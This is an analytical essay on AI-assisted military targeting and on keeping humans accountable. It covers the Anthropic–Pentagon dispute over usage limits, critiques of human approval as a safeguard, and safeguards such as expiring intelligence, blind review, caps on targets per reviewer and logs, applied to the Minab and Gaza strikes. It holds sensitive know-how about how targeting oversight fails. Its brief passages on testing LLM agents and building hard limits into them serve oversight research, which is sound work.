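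Britain also plans a *Digital Targeting Web*, a network meant to connect sensors with weapons across its armed forces by 2027. A satellite might find a target, and an aircraft, a drone or a cyber unit might then attack it. British forces tested a related prototype, Project ASGARD, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Human Rights Watch notes that its promoters said it cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The principle of understanding will be hard to uphold if the time saved is time an analyst would have used to ask why the software chose the target.

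France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits partial autonomy under human command. In a 2022 paper for the treaty talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features, including having no human control throughout a mission and no way to stop the weapon. A program that recommends targets to an officer has neither of these features, so neither the French nor the Chinese position rules it out. The European Union's AI Act does not restrict it either, because the Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

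### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because states have set so few rules, a supplier's contract can be the most specific limit on how a force uses a model. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security work, since March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

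In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), writing that today's leading models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not oppose such weapons on principle and thought they might one day prove critical to national defence. He listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he added that operational decisions were for the military to make, not any private company.

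The Pentagon saw the two limits as an attempt to control its operations. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Three days later he publicly accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. No commander could accept having to phone a company during an attack. But the judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

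In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which barred contractors from using its products in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged both designations. Lin struck one down in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The majority held that the supply chain risk designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in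 theory supply updates. By that reasoning, a supplier that trained a model to refuse to nominate people for attack could also count as a risk.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. According to The Vanguard USA, it argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force. By September, according to Constantin, 90 per cent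 of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic.

On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, because its terms forbade customers to use its software for "battlefield management" or weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the remarks. They do not match the court record, in which Anthropic had offered to keep only two restrictions. Michael may have had in mind the company's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter than those for the Pentagon. Battle management includes fusing intelligence and ranking targets, so a ban on it would cover precursor judgements, which the two restrictions Anthropic defended in court do not.

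OpenAI, a competitor that also supplies the Pentagon, published its own limits in July. They forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Marking a man as a fighter is certainly high-stakes, but it may not count as an automated decision if an officer later approves the strike. It is therefore unclear whether the second limit covers target nomination.

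### Is full autonomy the right place for a limit?

Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, argues that Anthropic's limit suggests human authorisation of an attack is the main safeguard. In her view, authorisation is a weak safeguard if the software has already produced a profile of the target. Suppose a civilian sometimes carries ammunition for an armed group. Whether soldiers may attack him depends on what he is doing at that moment. A person-scoring system matches him to a set of features and presents him to the officer as a target, without the circumstances needed to interpret those features.

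She objects to systems that generate targets themselves, but not to software that displays intelligence and leaves people to work out who may be attacked, because those people can still exercise judgement. She also suspects that armed forces use human approval to make their use of unpopular technology look careful, since the public expects soldiers to take care to spare civilians.

Villar's argument is strong against the use of Lavender that the Israeli officers described, but she goes too far in saying that such systems prevent operators from understanding the context. The Israeli intelligence officer who opened the "finals" spreadsheet found that it listed school pupils. Operators often fail to understand the context because they lack time or evidence, and a force can change that without changing the software. Villar's distinction between displaying and generating is also hard to apply.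 If a language model summarises thousands of detections and mentions only one compound, it has not formally nominated a target, but it has largely determined what the staff will look at next.

One of the best reasons for a supplier to set its limit at full autonomy is that the parties to a contract would struggle to agree on when a summary becomes a target nomination. A ban wide enough to cover every case would also rule out most intelligence analysis. The parties can usually tell, however, whether a weapon needs a person's approval before it attacks. Full autonomy also removes the last chance to catch a false identification.

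There is also a democratic argument against Anthropic policing individual target lists. Anthropic knows how Claude tends to fail, so it is qualified to say that the model is not ready for a task. But it knows much less about a particular war, and voters cannot remove its executives. Policing target lists would require access to classified operations and bring the company much closer to the veto that Hegseth accused it of seeking. Governments can set rules for target nomination without giving a private company that power.

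However, Anthropic's argument from reliability also applies when people review the targets a model proposes. If a model makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone, letting it propose them is safe only if people catch enough of those mistakes. The deferential reviewers in the earlier invented example approved 70 of 100 wrong nominations, yet each approval would have satisfied a limit on fully autonomous weapons. The limit makes sense as a supplier's minimum, but it depends on armed forces to make human review effective, and the rules that bind them seldom specify how.

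## Which safeguards would keep responsibility with people?

Human review can stop a bad attack only if the reviewers have the time, information and authority to reject it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that designers should build these conditions into the system. Staff should be able to reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work, and to see which model version, data and rules produced it. Doubtful cases should go automatically to a more senior reviewer, and no output should trigger an attack by itself. A force that keeps a human in the loop already meets the last requirement, but the others take more staff, different software or slower targeting. The evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from experiments on other tasks and from the failures in Gaza and Iran, not from trials with working targeting staffs.

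### Named people for settings and data

One safeguard is to have a named person sign for each threshold and each data source behind a target list. The officer who lowered the convoy model's threshold from 90 to 80 would have had to sign a statement that the number of civilian convoys in every 100 flagged would rise from 4 to 12, and send it to the commander. Signing takes a few minutes for each change of settings and adds no time for each target.

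The international lawyer Davit Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, proposes extending this to a *responsibility matrix*. For every stage, from collecting data to reviewing an attack, the matrix links the work to people or teams who have the power to act and must answer for their choices. The system's logs would contain the same information, so that investigators could trace a fault to its source years later. Part of a matrix for the compound might look like this:

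| Step | Who answers for it | Power that person needs | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the building's function | Database analyst | Withdraw the record | Images and their dates |
| Classifier's threshold | Targeting officer | Change it after telling the commander | Old and new error rates |
| Civilian estimate | Collateral damage analyst | Return the file as unreliable | Data behind the estimate |
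| Approval | Commander | Refuse or delay the attack | What the screen showed, and for how long |

The third column matters most because, if the analyst has no power to withdraw a record, investigators can only use the matrix to decide whom to blame. Requiring signatures also doesn't stop people who are willing to sign. Israeli commanders reportedly approved the general use of Lavender's lists, and a matrix might have identified them without changing their decision.

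*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) traced a hypothetical targeting program through the Pentagon's process for buying software. It found that the program's manager had to follow the department's policy on responsible AI, but the process did not require anyone to verify, before the program moved from planning to execution, that human oversight would work.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a registry that ties every AI system to an identified legal person. Each time a system acted, software would check its authority, which could be revoked. For armed forces, they suggest an Accountable Officer in the chain of command. The idea suits LLM agents, which may take many steps between orders, but they list practical testing as one of the open questions.

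### Duties for integrators

A matrix also needs an entry for the integrators who fit the software into the organisation. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory induction training for them, minimum standards for their responsibilities, and regular discussions with users during and after integration. Their contracts should also reflect that the job is safety-critical.

Müller and colleagues also set out ten "pillars", each with questions for developers, integrators and users. The first covers whether anyone should be using the AI for a given purpose at all, and the last covers what people will do if it goes wrong. They illustrate the need for such questions with a case from 1942, when Japanese naval operators kept using the same codeword for Midway, which helped American codebreakers discover where the navy planned to attack. They argue that better training would have led the operators to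 use several codewords.

In targeting, one of an integrator's most useful duties would be to write a one-page list of the checks that the software does not make. At Central Command, that list would have included checking for outdated intelligence. Müller and colleagues say the pillars have been tried in industry, research and teaching, but they report no test in decisions about war. The main difficulty is finding people who understand both the software and the staff's work.

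### Old records and copied sources

Each piece of intelligence could show when someone last confirmed it and expire after a set period. The period should depend on how quickly the fact can change. A rocket launcher's position might expire within an hour, and a building's function within a year. Khachatryan similarly wants AI systems to switch to surveillance only when conditions are uncertain, so that they don't act on outdated or corrupted data.

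The Minab school strike shows why a warning is not enough. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, ignoring alerts about old intelligence directly contributed to the strike. An effective expiry date would block the nomination until somebody had checked the site again. A commander could override the block only by giving their name and a written reason. The main drawback is the time analysts would need to recheck expired records.

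Hurried staff could also renew a record's date without checking it properly. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from 2018, about eight years before the strike, showed painted walls and a football pitch. If both accounts are right, the age of the images does not fully explain the mistake. Anyone renewing a record should therefore have to attach a new image and state the building's current use.

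A second source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 database entries are wrong, checking them against a separate source that reveals 80 per cent of the errors would leave 10 undetected. A summary copied from the same database would reveal none of the errors, even if three people signed it.

Checking building targets against an independent source could take little time. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If the software flagged 80 of 1,000 sites, analysts could review the flagged sites in 20 working hours, at 15 minutes each. An enemy could add a false school to a public map to protect a barracks, so a flag should lead to a closer look and not automatically remove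 the target.

The rule would be much harder to satisfy when applied to people. For a man on Lavender's list, a second source might be an informant or an intercepted message. If staff had no second source, they would have to drop the name, and the list might become much shorter. Commanders under pressure for more targets would then have a strong reason to waive the rule.

### Giving reviewers a real chance to disagree

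To reduce anchoring, software could hide its label until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, with "cannot tell" as one of the options. In a 2021 experiment on food choices, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think for themselves, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing explanations alone, but participants liked them less.

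People who decide first may still give in to the software afterwards. The participants in Holbrook's drone experiment also answered before the robot did, and they reversed themselves in most disagreements. Sending each disagreement to a second reviewer would be safer than letting the first one switch. If reviewers and software disagreed on a tenth of 340 targets a day, the 34 extra reviews would take 17 hours at half an hour each, or about two people's working day. Deciding without the label would also use up much of the time it was meant to save, so a force might hide the label only for the most dangerous cases and a random sample of the rest.

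These safeguards all depend on reviewers having enough time. After Minab, Defense One (2026) concluded that Maven lets staff move from generating targets to selecting them faster than people can validate the steps. A cap on targets per reviewer would hold back the remaining targets until someone had time to review them. At half an hour per file, one person can review 16 files in an eight-hour shift. The average of about 340 targets a day in the Iran war would need 22 reviewers, and a list of 1,000 would need 63 reviewers to finish in one day or 13 to finish in five.

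The same limit should apply to the officer who gives the final approval. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is true if one officer approves every target in turn for all 24 hours, but several officers working in parallel would each have more time.

Reviewers also need evidence to examine. Blanchard and Bruun argue that efforts to reduce the risks of decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its outputs. For the compound, the screen could show the latest images, the error rate for such labels in testing and any report suggesting that the buildings were a dormitory.

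However, explanations can raise trust without improving accuracy. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. A well-written paragraph about why the compound must be a barracks could therefore lead a reviewer to accept a mistake, while a photograph gives the reviewer a chance to notice it. The display also has to be simple. Müller and colleagues cite an American military planning tool from 2003 whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided its richer options. Reviewers may likewise miss a warning that takes three clicks to reach.

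Training should cover the particular system's known errors. Air Force Times quotes an interviewee who said that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. A reviewer who knows this will not assume that a field is empty because the screen shows no targets. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that reviewers need knowledge of the subject, support in their role, and training in the pitfalls of human-in-the-loop arrangements.

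The best evidence for training reviewers to reject wrong advice is Shaw and Nave's finding that people who received feedback and payment did so about twice as often. Reviewers could practise on old files with known answers, including some with false labels. A general introduction to AI cannot replace this practice, which reviewers would need to repeat whenever engineers retrained the model.

### The power to stop an attack, and records of it

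Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm could have the power to stop a target nomination until someone resolves their doubts, without having to prove that the target was wrong. Central Command's team once had ten people. If they had divided 1,000 targets among themselves in an eight-hour shift, they would have had less than five minutes for each. The one person who remained would have had under 30 seconds. Such staff would therefore have to concentrate on the riskiest files, such as old records in built-up areas. A commander who lifted their hold should have to record the reason.

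The Straits Times reported that Central Command held a symposium in October on reducing civilian harm. Expert advice can help staff write better procedures, but it does not give anyone the power to stop a particular attack.

After a mistaken strike, logs can help to prevent another. War on the Rocks points to the review of the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed. Investigators cannot do this when nobody can trace how software nominated a target. Khachatryan calls for tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. For an LLM agent, these would have to include the data it discarded and the contents of its memory at the time. Storing the records securely costs money but takes little of the reviewers' time.

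Someone also has to be willing to read the logs. Cohen reported that the stage of damage assessment nobody ordered for Minab had angered the White House about a year earlier by contradicting President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iranian nuclear facilities. The director of the agency that produced that assessment later lost his job. An independent body should therefore hold copies of the logs and be able to open an inquiry without the commander's permission.

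### Davidovic's two options for LLM agents

LLM agents are a harder case because, Davidovic argues, they displace human judgement from the stages that best explain why an attack happens. She considers whether governments should ban such agents from data fusion, intelligence analysis and battle management in lethal operations, or stop relying on human judgement as the main safeguard there.

She rejects a ban as unrealistic. Companies already use these agents widely for similar tasks, defence firms use them to develop and test other AI, and armed forces are investing in them. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people command autonomous vehicles in plain language. She leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world.

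Her argument is stronger against an international ban than against a national one. It would be difficult for other states to verify whether a rival's fusion software contained an agent, but a single military could refuse to buy one for this purpose. Whatever governments think about a ban, Davidovic recommends four steps now:

- *Do not rely on human judgement where it has no effect.* She calls nominal oversight or a final signature in such cases "window-dressing", which distracts from better ways to reduce the risk.
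- *Develop new tests.* These should include attempts to make the agent fail, trials in real conditions and tests of people and machines working together.
- *Build limits into the agent.* Some rules should be outside the language model's power to interpret. For example, ordinary code could block any building whose latest image is more than 30 days old.
- *Decide how far human judgement may be from the outcome.* The answer depends on whether its purpose is safety, responsibility, human dignity or stable institutions.

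The last step exposes a disagreement about purpose. If the purpose is safety, a thoroughly tested agent with firm limits might be acceptable even though nobody follows its reasoning. But no test result would be enough if the purpose is to respect the people who may be killed by having a human consider their case. Davidovic adds that people who supervise agents through other agents would need different training and their own rules of responsibility.

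### Choosing which judgements stay human

War on the Rocks is more optimistic about combining oversight with speed. It argues that allied governments should agree now on which judgements stay human, before they fully integrate these systems, and then redesign oversight around those judgements. It borrows a distinction from British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should.

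A War on the Rocks article gives an example in which intelligence staff have found an enemy commander responsible for many allied deaths. An attack would be lawful, and he is about to move to an unknown place, but he is in contact with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire. Somebody has to weigh the chance to kill him against the probable collapse of the talks. The article treats this as a human decision, though it allows that the limits could shift as AI improves.

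AI could help with such decisions by finding precedents and pointing out allies' concerns. It could also act as a *red team* by repeatedly testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. A second model might detect a missing fact faster than any human could. But if it relied on the same database as the first, it would probably have accepted the Minab site too. War on the Rocks acknowledges other difficulties, for example that software can narrow a commander's options in advance and that questioning the machine can use up the time it saved.

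Human judgements can also be inaccurate. People had classified the Minab building, for example. An agreement among allies would therefore have to cover the quality of the evidence as well as who makes the decision. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether decision support needs its own international talks, which could be one place to start.

### Speed and routine approval

Opponents can object that an adversary may not slow down. A force that spends half an hour on each file could lose launchers, aircraft or its own soldiers. War on the Rocks accepts that Western forces must match their rivals' capabilities, but argues that restraint helps hold alliances together and sustain public support. That is a reasonable long-term argument, but it doesn't address immediate threats, such as a missile approaching a ship.

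The amount of review should depend on how urgent the attack is. Khachatryan would allow pre-authorised defences within strict limits of place and time, require quick but explicit approval for urgent operations, and keep full deliberation for strategic strikes. The school building had stood in the same place for years. Planners wanted to hit many sites before Iran could respond, so they would have lost surprise by checking them all on the first day, but not by checking them in advance.

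Another objection is that extra approvals can become routine. A fifth signature might make the first four people less careful. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes one incentive for routine approval. If a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a part, organisations can benefit from saying a human is in the loop without explaining what that person does. Airport security services test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray feed. Targeting staffs could likewise add files with known errors and count how many the reviewers reject, as long as the software prevented anyone from attacking those targets.

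Blocking an unsafe choice avoids relying on another signature, but *Don't blame me* (2026) raises the dilemma that such restrictions may make decisions safer while weakening the moral responsibility that was the reason for having a human overseer. The loss seems small when software blocks a target whose record has expired, because the commander still decides about every other target. Whoever sets the expiry period also takes on part of the responsibility and should sign for it.

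### The safeguards applied to Minab and Gaza

The table shows whether each safeguard would probably have caught the reported errors before an attack, assuming that the published accounts are accurate and that commanders would have respected the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Minab | Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Named person signs for thresholds and data | Perhaps, if the signatory had to confirm the building's current use | Unlikely; commanders reportedly approved the lists knowingly |
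| Intelligence expires and blocks nomination | Probably; alerts alone failed | For targets who had left home, probably; for wrongly marked men, unlikely |
| Reviewer judges before seeing the machine's answer | Only with a recent image | Perhaps, with enough time and evidence |
| Independent second source | Probably; public listings showed the school | Probably for many names, with a much shorter list |
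| Cap on targets per reviewer | Perhaps, with an instruction to check current use | Perhaps, but only with evidence beyond the score |
| Outputs show evidence and uncertainty | Perhaps, if the screen showed recent images | Perhaps for individual errors; commanders had already accepted a known error rate |
| Logs for later reconstruction | No, but they could help to prevent a repeat | Not the first errors; later ones perhaps |
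| Civilian-harm staff can stop a nomination | Perhaps; they knew the no-strike list was out of date | Perhaps for strikes on family homes |
| Training on known errors | Perhaps; staff would have known that Maven did not check for old data | Unlikely; officers already knew of the errors |
| Defined duties for integrators | Perhaps, by connecting the analyst's tool to the database | Unlikely; the main problem was how commanders chose to use the lists |
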